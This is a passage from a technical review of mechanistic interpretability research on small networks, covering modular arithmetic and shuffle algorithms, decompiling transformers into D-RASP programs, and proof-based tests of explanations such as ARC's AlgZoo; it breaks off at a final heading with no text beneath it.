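The two numbers cancel exactly when the middle positions agree. If the first shuffle moves position 5 to position 2, and the second moves position 2 to position 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. Twenty-five facts of the form "position 5 moves to position 2", one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles. The shuffles that share such a fact form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the group of all shuffles. Across 128 networks for five items and 100 for six, more than 99 per cent of the neurons had inputs that followed the cosets of some smaller group.

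Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the traces, so the correlation doesn't distinguish the two accounts. They looked for interventions where the predictions differ. ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, so a single neuron can't distinguish some wrong answers from the right one, whereas an absolute value is zero only when the numbers cancel. If the coset account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, even though the network was trained with ReLU. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account doesn't predict. Flipping the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it at 100 per cent, as the coset account predicts.

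Chughtai and colleagues had examined weights, activations and ablations, the same kinds of evidence that supported the clock algorithm. Both teams could also run every possible input through a very small network and draw on a century of mathematics about the task. Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Other researchers have since turned explanations of such networks into formal proofs, which is a stricter test.

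### Approximate remainders

Exact cosets can't explain how networks add modulo 59 or 113, because a group with a prime number of elements contains no smaller groups except the trivial one. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that networks instead use approximate cosets in a version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

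The theorem lets us split a large modular sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 9 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. The sum, 17, has remainder 2 in both cases, and the only number below 15 with both remainders is 2. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset (for remainder 2 modulo 3, the numbers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14), and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

The number 59 is prime, so it can't be divided evenly, but a wave of frequency 4 still peaks near 0, 15, 30 and 44. These peaks are almost evenly spaced, so they resemble a coset, and a neuron that follows the wave responds to numbers close to them. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the right answer is the number that fits them all. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *p*. On this account, the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways to carry out the same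 general plan.

In the original analysis, Nanda and colleagues described the neurons with products of waves in *a* and *b*. McCracken and colleagues also found that a simpler formula, one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, fits first-layer neurons best, and that only later layers need products.

### Are the clock and the pizza different?

In December 2025, some of the same researchers argued that Zhong and colleagues' two kinds of transformer learn the same algorithm (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one at a time. Each neuron's input is roughly cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*), where *φ* and *ψ* shift the two waves. They proved that only two shapes are then likely. If *φ* = *ψ* in every neuron, the inputs for all pairs of numbers fill a flat disc, the shape that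 comes from adding two points on a circle, as in the pizza algorithm. If *φ* and *ψ* are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock algorithm would produce a plain circle, which can't occur under these conditions.

To see which shapes occur in practice, the researchers trained 703 networks with one hidden layer. Transformers with equal attention and those with ordinary attention both had closely matched shifts, with almost identical distributions. They also downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a typical clock. Its neurons' inputs formed a disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of their variation. A torus appeared only in networks that received the vectors for *a* and *b* side by side instead of added or mixed by attention.

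This is strong evidence about the first step of the computation, but the networks' scores do differ. A weighted sum of clock terms explained 95 per cent of the variance in Nanda and colleagues' network, whereas the clock formula explained only about 75 per cent in the equal-attention network. Clock and pizza may therefore differ only by degree, in how strongly the scores depend on *a* − *b*.

A step like the one in the clock algorithm seems to occur in at least one other kind of network. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a small image generator to add modulo 23, with pictures of the letters A to W standing for the numbers. Given two pictures, it had to draw the letter for their sum. In the version with one fixed picture per letter, the generator grokked. Its attention weights and values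 both contained waves at four frequencies, and just before the nonlinear step of the MLP, products such as cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*) had mostly replaced the separate waves. In the disc account, such products appear only after the nonlinear step.

The general picture of numbers as angles on several circles still holds after all these corrections. Researchers still dispute how a network gets from the two angles to their sum. Match accuracy can't settle this, because a clock program and a pizza program give the same answer to every sum.

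### One algorithm, many circuit sizes

Networks with the same algorithm can spread it over very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31 while varying the learning rule, which is how training calculates and applies weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm. But with the standard rule, the first hidden layer effectively used 154 of its 256 neurons, and about 84 neurons were nearly idle.

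The researchers traced this to uneven corrections during training, because neurons that receive only small corrections fade under weight decay. When they rescaled the corrections to be equal in size for every neuron, the effective number of neurons rose to 254, while test accuracy dropped slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The gap was wider in a layer of 2,048 neurons, where the effective number was 332 without rescaling and 2,046 with it. Deleting random neurons harmed the spread-out circuits less, but the concentrated ones could lose more of their least important neurons. The concentrated circuits also learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using idle neurons.

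The available operations matter even more than the learning rule. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that a network with sine in place of ReLU needs only two hidden neurons to add any quantity of numbers modulo *p*. One neuron can compute the sine of the total angle, and the other can compute its cosine by shifting the angle a quarter turn. The last matrix then scores the candidates as in the clock algorithm, with a single frequency. A ReLU network of the same design needs more neurons as the quantity of numbers grows, and no single network of this kind can be right for both two and three numbers, for example. Most of the neurons in the ReLU networks approximate waves with straight lines, a step that a person describing the method would write as "cosine", so a circuit's size is a poor guide to how complicated its algorithm is.

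### Multiplication and the right order of numbers

Small transformers also grok multiplication modulo a prime. Two studies from 2024 reported that the solutions used waves of every frequency, which made them look much messier than the solutions for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that both studies had arranged the numbers in the wrong order before looking for waves.

The right order comes from the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0:

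| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 5 and 4 happen to have exponents 5 and 4, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The third power of 3 is 6 modulo 7, and so is 5 × 4 = 20. So multiplication is addition with the numbers relabeled, and a network can solve it by placing each number on a circle according to its exponent.

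Nguyen trained a transformer of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply modulo 113, then looked for waves in both orders.

| | Ordinary order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration on a few frequencies (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons that follow a single frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The same pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80 per cent of repeated runs with 113. Nguyen doesn't claim that it is the only solution networks can learn. The evidence is less complete than for addition, because it consists of structure in the embeddings and neurons, with no ablations to test whether the network depends on the four frequencies.

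The algorithm was equally simple in any order, but researchers could see it only when they ordered the numbers by discrete logarithm. Nothing in the weights indicates that order. Nguyen knew to try it because number theorists had long used discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Addition was easier to reverse-engineer because its waves show up in the ordinary order. If nobody has worked out a task's mathematics, a researcher who sees a jumble of frequencies can't tell whether the network has no simple algorithm or has one in coordinates nobody has tried.

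## Automatic decompilation of ordinarily trained transformers

Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) automated much of the search for such an algorithm. Their software translates a small, ordinarily trained transformer with the standard architecture into an exactly equivalent but very long D-RASP program. It then deletes and simplifies lines as long as the program still behaves like the network. The program's variables refer to tokens and positions in the input, so nobody has to guess which directions in the residual stream matter. A later stage still involves guesswork, because people wrote the list of known operations that the software tries on each step.

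### D-RASP

D-RASP keeps RASP's `select` and `aggregate` operations but computes them with the arithmetic of real attention. A variable holds a list of numbers at each position, and every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. `token` has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for the rest. `pos` encodes the current position in the same way.

`select` returns a score for each pair of positions instead of true or false. It looks up each score in a table with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. `aggregate` adds up the scores from one or more selectors, applies softmax, and averages a variable under the resulting weights. An elementwise operation represents an MLP and can be any function of the variables at one position. `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token, and the program adds up these scores to make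 its prediction.

A table with 10,000 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere means "key equals query", because softmax then gives almost all attention to matching positions. Smaller numbers represent preferences, such as attending somewhat more to one letter than to another, which RASP's true-or-false selectors cannot express.

D-RASP is still close to the theory of length generalisation. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP programs compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs under three restrictions. The D-RASP programs must not use `pos`, they must round their results to a fixed precision, and the exponential of every score must be a fraction or zero.

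### Multiplying out the network

The exact translation is possible because most of a transformer is linear. At the input, the residual stream is the sum E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the network's tables of token and position vectors. If M is the product of a head's query and key matrices, the attention score between positions *i* and *j* is:

score(*i*, *j*) = (E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ M (E·tokenⱼ + P·posⱼ)

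Multiplying this out gives four terms, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select`. The table for the first term is EᵀME, which can be calculated from the weights. Its entry for *a* and *b* is the score the head gives to an earlier *b* when the current token is *a*.

A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines:

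| Lines | Operation | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | `select` | The four parts of the attention score |
| 5–6 | `aggregate` | The average of `token` and the average of `pos`, under the combined weights |
| 7 | Elementwise operation | The MLP, applied to the two inputs and the two averages |
| 8–12 | `project` | Next-token scores from each of the five variables |
| 13 | Softmax | The prediction |

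In a deeper network, a second-layer head can read all five variables, so it needs 25 selectors instead of four. Each variable stands for one path through the network, such as "the token, averaged by head 1 and then by head 3". The MLP is nonlinear, so its output starts a new set of paths.

The width of the residual stream doesn't affect the program's length, because the matrix products sum over the stream's dimensions. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed one formula for each dimension, and a single dimension rarely means anything.

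Layer normalisation would block the multiplication, so Huang and colleagues replace its division by the vector's spread with multiplication by a constant, fitted separately for each place where a component reads the stream. The network's behaviour must survive this change, a requirement they call the linear layer norm assumption.

Some evidence suggests that larger models can do without layer normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model, which raised the prediction loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, by only 0.03. But their method involves further training, so a program extracted afterwards would describe the retrained model. Huang and colleagues leave the trained network as it is, and for some networks no choice of constants works.

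### Counting the lines

Huang and colleagues publish a short function that counts the lines of the full program. It can count each MLP either as one operation or as several separate functions of single variables. Splitting the MLPs makes the program longer at first but easier to simplify, and the figures below assume it. Let *H* be the number of heads per layer and *n*ₗ the number of variables after layer *l*. There are two variables at the start. In each layer, every head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the split MLP then doubles the total:

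*n*₀ = 2, *n*ₗ = 2(1 + *H*)*n*ₗ₋₁

Each head needs one selector for every pair of variables. With the aggregations, the MLP operations and the final projections, a network of *L* layers takes:

lines = Σₗ [*H*·*n*ₗ₋₁² + (1 + 2*H*)·*n*ₗ₋₁] + *n*_L + 2

For four layers with four heads each, this gives the 16,201,616 lines mentioned in the introduction:

| Part of the program | Variables available beforehand | Lines |
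|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Final scores and prediction | 20,000 | 20,002 |

Nearly all the lines are selectors in the last layer, where each of the four heads has 2,000 × 2,000 of them. With only one layer, the total is 34 + 20 + 2 = 56. For 12 layers with 12 heads each, the size of GPT-2 small, the same function gives about 6.5 × 10³² lines. No computer could store that program, so the software never writes it out in full.

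### Pruning before unfolding

The software instead prunes in three stages, expanding only what survived the previous stage. The first stage prunes connections between whole components, such as the connection from a head in layer 1 to the queries of a head in layer 3. Cutting one connection removes every path that runs through it. The second stage splits the surviving connections into individual paths and prunes those. The third splits each head's attention score into pairs of query and key variables and removes the pairs that make no real difference.

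Trying every combination of cuts would take too long, so each connection gets a trainable gate, a number that sets the probability of keeping it. Training adjusts all the gates together to reduce the sum of two penalties, one for the difference between the pruned network's output probabilities and the original's, and one for the number of connections kept. The software replaces each cut connection with a constant trained to do the least harm, following Li and Janson's optimal ablation. Huang and colleagues repeat the process with different weights on the second penalty and take the shortest resulting program with at least 90 per cent match accuracy.

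Both networks trained to find the most frequent letter reduced to three-line programs in this way. The first line averages `token` over all positions so far, with equal weights. For "obro", with a marker before and after it, the result is 2/6 for o and 1/6 for each other token. The second line uses these shares as scores, leaving out the markers, and the third picks the highest. The three-line program omits the four selectors of the 13-line program because the attention is uniform, and it omits the MLP because removing it doesn't change the answer.

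### Naming the operations

The program that remains after pruning still contains learned tables and MLPs. For each MLP, the software records up to 20,000 inputs and outputs and tries to reproduce them with known functions, such as "leave the input unchanged" or "keep only the largest entry". It also tries to replace the tables with patterns such as "key equals query", "one position earlier" and "every third position". It keeps a replacement if the program's match accuracy remains high enough. It then trains any unexplained tables to contain mostly zeros and whole numbers.

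This step is less automatic than the others because most operations have no match in the library. In the published programs, the software replaced 34 per cent of the `select` tables, 30 per cent of the `project` tables and 19 per cent of the MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest by studying a picture of each table or, for each MLP, a list of sample inputs and the tokens whose scores those inputs raise.

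Across all the networks that Huang and colleagues could decompile, match accuracy averaged 93 per cent after the first stage of pruning and 95 per cent at the end. But they apply the 90 per cent threshold to the pruned program, and two of the 22 published programs fell below it when the library operations were inserted. A program that finds the more frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings dropped from 92 to 80 per cent, and one of the programs for counting upwards dropped from 94 to 86 per cent.

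### The copying program

The clearest result comes from a network with two layers of one head each, which Huang and colleagues trained to copy lists of numbers without repeats. Given a start marker, the list 1, 3, 4, 2 and a separator, it writes 1, 3, 4, 2 and an end marker. With clearer variable names, the extracted program is:

```
1  one_back = select(query: pos, key: pos, if key == query - 1)
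2  previous = aggregate(one_back, token)
3  matches  = select(query: token, key: previous, if key == query)
4  next     = aggregate(matches, token)
5  scores   = project(next, onto the same token)
6  default  = constant scores that favour the end marker
7  output   = softmax(scores + default)
```

Line 1 makes each position select the one before it, and line 2 copies the token found there. The start marker has nothing before it, so it selects itself. After these two lines, each position holds its own token and the preceding one:

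| `token` | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `previous` | start | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Line 3 compares the current token with `previous` at all positions so far. If the network has just written a 3, the match is the position that holds 4, because a 3 came before it. Line 4 fetches the 4 and line 5 gives it a high score. The separator follows a special rule and matches the positions where `previous` is the start marker. The whole list comes out like this:

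| Current token | Tokens at the matching positions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | start, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | separator | end marker |

Line 5 gives no score to markers, so only the 1 receives a score in the first row. In the last row nothing receives a score, so the constant in line 6 determines the output and the network stops.

Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head. One head labels each position with the preceding token, and a head in a later layer uses the labels to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Other researchers had already found induction heads in language models, and Zhou and colleagues had written this algorithm by hand to explain why networks can copy strings without repeats at new lengths. Here, decompilation recovered it from a trained network's weights.

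The program matches the network on 94 per cent of inputs. When Huang and colleagues only rounded the learned tables instead of replacing them with library operations, the same diagonals appeared, though less cleanly, so the library operations did not create the pattern. The program for a network trained to copy lists backwards is similar, but it looks up the token before the earlier occurrence instead of the one after it.

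### Sorting, brackets and repeated tokens

The sorting program has five lines and a single head. Its learned table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. If the input is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the network has just written 9, most of the attention goes to 10 and a little to 15. The MLP then keeps only the largest share, so the network writes 10. After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads over the whole input, which makes the MLP favour the end marker. This method differs from both the hand-written RASP program, which counts how many tokens are smaller, and the bucket sort that Weiss and colleagues inferred. Their networks had to output the whole list at once, while this one writes one number at a time and can start from the last one it wrote.

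For brackets, Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of a (open) and b (close) that never go more than a fixed number of levels deep. At each step, the network has to mark every token that could come next. The program for four levels has one attention step, which averages all the tokens so far. There is always exactly one start marker, so dividing by its share turns the averages back into counts, much like the counting method in the original RASP paper. After "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for a and 1/4 for b, and the depth is:

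(1/2 − 1/4) ÷ 1/4 = 1

An MLP allows another *a* if the depth is below four, a *b* if the depth is above zero, and the end of the string if the depth is exactly zero. The software found no library operation for this MLP, so the researchers worked out these rules from sample inputs. The programs for two and twelve levels give *a* and *b* unequal weights and need extra lines to correct for this, although a program as short as the one for four levels would work.

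One training run produced different programs at two checkpoints. The task was to copy strings in which single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not, so the network had to match the last two tokens. After 3,300 training steps, it did this by adding two selectors, one for each token of the pair. A position that matched both got the highest score, which is also how Tracr compiles "and". By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, with an entry for every possible triple, and attention compared the triples. The network's accuracy hardly changed between the two checkpoints, so a program extracted from one checkpoint may not describe a later one.

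### Which networks had a program

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many settings and kept the network that did best on the longer inputs.

| | Tasks where the best network generalised | Decompiled | Tasks where it did not | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
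| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats, the same tasks that Zhou and colleagues' networks failed on. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as the bracket strings.

Some of the nine successes with formal languages were easy. Three of the decompiled programs use no attention. In the language of strings that repeat "10", for example, the current token determines what can come next, so the program is a single table. For strings of only 1s, the program is a constant.

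Huang and colleagues take the pattern to mean that transformers that generalise tend to contain short programs and are easier to interpret than others of about the same size. They suggest that the remaining networks use heuristics or tangled mechanisms that can't be reduced to a short program. On this view, a failed decompilation is a finding about the network rather than a fault of the method.

### Do only generalising networks contain programs?

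Part of the pattern follows from how the researchers measured success. A correct program can agree with a network only on inputs that the network gets right. One of the networks trained to copy lists without repeats was right on every input of up to 50 tokens, on 8.3 per cent of those with 51 to 100, and on none of the longer ones. The test inputs were spread evenly over lengths up to 150, so the seven-line copying program could have matched this network on only about 36 per cent of them, even if the network ran that same algorithm at the lengths where it worked. To reach 90 per cent, a program would have had to reproduce the network's mistakes.

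Huang and colleagues tested for this problem on six networks that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate at the training lengths but failed on long inputs. When they required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once the software had made layer normalisation linear. Long inputs therefore explain some of the failures but not all.

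A snapshot of the successful copying network, taken after 1,400 training steps, also supports the researchers' view. The network was right on 99.9 per cent of inputs at the training lengths and on 81 per cent of the longest ones. A correct copying program could have matched its output on about 93 per cent of all inputs, but the method found no such program. Layer normalisation seems to have mattered in this network until near the end of training.

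The other difficulty is that networks usually fail at the first step, when constants replace layer normalisation. Failing there shows that the network relies on the division, but it doesn't rule out a short program, which could include a division too. On the five formal languages that generalised without being decompiled, the networks were 100 per cent accurate even on the longest inputs, but all failed at this step. One had learned brackets up to three levels deep. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the program for four levels would solve that task, so a short program exists. The network may compute the answer in some other way, or it may follow a similar program in a form that the method can't handle.

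One of the other four languages consists of strings whose last letter, ignoring a filler letter, is a particular letter. It has no C-RASP program, and networks in the earlier study by Huang, Yang and colleagues failed to generalise on it. The new network may have passed only because its test strings were not chosen to be difficult.

Huang and colleagues dropped the assumption by leaving layer normalisation in place, then pruned the failed networks again. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 per cent. This is better evidence that the networks are tangled, but the requirement to match long inputs again counts against networks that fail on such inputs.

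Repeated training runs weaken the link further. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks with the same settings, varying only the random starting point. They counted a network as generalising if it was more than 90 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
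| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting upwards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 4 |

At least three networks had an extractable program but did not generalise, and at least three others generalised but had no extractable program. Some of these may have fallen just short of the 90 per cent cut-off used in both tests. For counting upwards, only one network in ten generalised, so success on all eight tasks depended partly on searching for a network that worked.

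In the experiments, the method succeeds far more often on networks that generalise. The other networks may still contain programs that it missed, because it can only find programs that use no division by the spread and, in the main experiments, also match the network at input lengths where the network fails.

### What a program adds to a circuit

The pruning step is a form of circuit discovery, and its first stage uses the same kind of graph as earlier work on circuits. But a single connection in such a graph can carry several D-RASP variables at once, such as the current token and an average of earlier tokens, so it is harder to interpret than a line of the program.

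Ten networks trained separately to find the most frequent letter had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten decompiled to the same program. The programs can match when the circuits differ because a program doesn't specify which head carries out a step. Someone comparing only the circuits could have concluded that the networks had learned seven different solutions. Three other tasks had the same pattern on a smaller scale. On sorting, the software found one circuit but two programs, because the later simplification steps didn't always end in the same operations.

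Tracing whole paths also avoids misreading MLPs. The logit lens, a common shortcut, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the component promotes. This is misleading if the component affects the answer only through a later head, because that head transforms the output first or uses it only to decide where to attend. The decompiler instead applies the matrices along the path that survived pruning. This can still go wrong if a later head mixes several positions before another unexplained MLP, so the software prints a warning in such cases.

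Researchers can already use circuit discovery on language models, whereas nobody has yet applied this decompiler to one. The current version requires a separate learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2, but many newer models represent positions differently. More fundamentally, Huang and colleagues write in their conference slides that a whole language model probably has no short RASP program, though it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks. They reason that ordinary text involves grammar and a vast range of facts, while each of their networks had to learn only one rule.

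## Testing explanations with proofs and rival programs

Match accuracy compares only outputs, so it can't show whether a network runs the same algorithm as the program extracted from it. Ablations test the network's internals, but in the dispute over shuffles, two teams studied the same kind of network and inferred different algorithms. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging explanations more strictly, by whether they help prove something about the network.

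### Short proofs of accuracy

A proof in this sense is a calculation on the weights that guarantees the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. A guarantee of "at least 0 per cent" takes no work. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but requires a great deal of computation and no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should yield a high guarantee from a short calculation. A wrong explanation yields a guarantee that is low but still true, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

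Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random starting points, and each had one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if a list contains 50, 49 and two small numbers, the 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest.

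There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. One proof avoids checking them all by using the fact that attention takes an average. Suppose the list is 3, 20, 50, 7. The proof keeps the largest number and the last one, and fills the other places with copies of the largest and of one other number from the list, as in 3, 3, 50, 7 and 20, 20, 50, 7. A mixture of 3s and 20s can't distort the head's output more than the worse of the two does alone, so if the network is right on all these simpler lists, it is right on the original. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, so it needn't check every order. This leaves about 179,000 combinations, roughly 1 per cent of the original number. The arithmetic falls much further, because the proof multiplies the network's matrices once and reuses the results.

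A still shorter proof groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them, so it doesn't have to go through combinations of three numbers.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Group the small numbers and assume the worst | 70.2% | 2 million |
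| The same, with cruder worst-case assumptions | 34.9% | 2 million |

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally used more of the explanation and gave looser guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. So a low guarantee can mean that the explanation is incomplete, that the network only roughly matches it, or that the proof uses it poorly.

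### How small errors add up

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation treats as noise. The head's table of attention scores consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, and replacing the whole table with it causes only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

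The same thing happens with ordinary sums. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but without a reason for the cancellation, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel in a neural network. The networks they studied had only one layer, and errors can compound further with each added layer.

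### Proofs about modular addition

The accounts of modular addition had left a gap in the MLP. Zhong and colleagues had shown what the MLP does in a network that uses the pizza algorithm, but only by running it on every pair of numbers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does this. Each neuron receives a wave of one main frequency with its own shift, *φ*, applies ReLU, and contributes a wave shifted by 2*φ* to the scores. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral. If *w* is 2π*k*/*p*, as before, and *φ* runs from −π to π, the integral is:

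∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right-hand side is the clock score for one frequency, apart from the factor of ⅔. The pizza algorithm's extra factor, which depends on *a* − *b*, is the same for every neuron, so it stays outside the integral. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under the curve.

The researchers calculated an upper bound on the error by going through the neurons once and working out how far each rectangle could be from the curve if the curve were as steep as possible. The bound holds for every *a*, *b* and *c*, and they didn't have to run the network on any of them to calculate it. For the four frequencies of their main network, the bounds were between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's typical size. The actual error, measured on all inputs, was 3 to 5 per cent. The bounds are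 loose because rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this.

The work also found that the pizza account had missed part of the mechanism. The pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 98 per cent for the clock formula. Most neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

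### Proofs about shuffles

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival accounts of how networks combine shuffles of five items. Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that the networks multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues that they check cosets. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. In the simplest case, it consists of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each shuffle moves these points onto one another. The network needs one neuron for every ordered pair of points, or 25. Another set of matrices of the same size requires ten points and therefore 100 neurons, which explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned it less often.

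In an idealised network with this structure, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. A single run therefore gives the right answer's lead for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The proof then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones, and counts a pair as correct only if the right answer's lead is larger than that difference.

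The researchers applied this to 100 trained networks. Checking every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Inspection showed that many of the networks where the proof failed lacked the proposed structure. For example, some pairs of points had no neuron. For the 55 networks that didn't visibly depart from the structure, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0 per cent for every network.

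This result weakens the case for the coset account. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and the results again seemed to support it. They conclude that an intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation but is weaker evidence for one. A proof with a tight guarantee, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, while a useless guarantee is weaker evidence against one, because the researchers may have translated a partly correct explanation badly.

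### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that full explanation stops working while models are still very small. AlgZoo is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC, which also funded Gross and colleagues' project, describes in detail three recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

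| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | 99% |

The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC requires an explanation to give an estimate of the network's accuracy that follows from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. One test is whether this estimate is at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. A harder test, "surprise accounting", adds up in bits all the facts about the weights that the explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the accuracy given the explanation. Full understanding means that the total is no larger than the amount of selection that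 training applied to the weights.

For the smallest network, ARC checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits) and compared pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input (4 bits). In two other regions, it found the coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits). From these 40 bits, it calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection.

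In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons approximately do. One tracks the largest number before the latest, and others calculate maximums that leave out one number. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that is more accurate than the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match them to parts of their own design, so they don't know whether the trained network uses the same algorithm. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such models as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

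ARC doesn't require its estimates to be proofs, so it can treat unexplained noise as random instead of assuming the worst case. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC used this approach to estimate the average output of untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Some estimates were as accurate as random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, the method depends on the weights being random and doesn't account for the structure that training creates. ARC is working on an extension to trained networks.

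### Many explanations for one network

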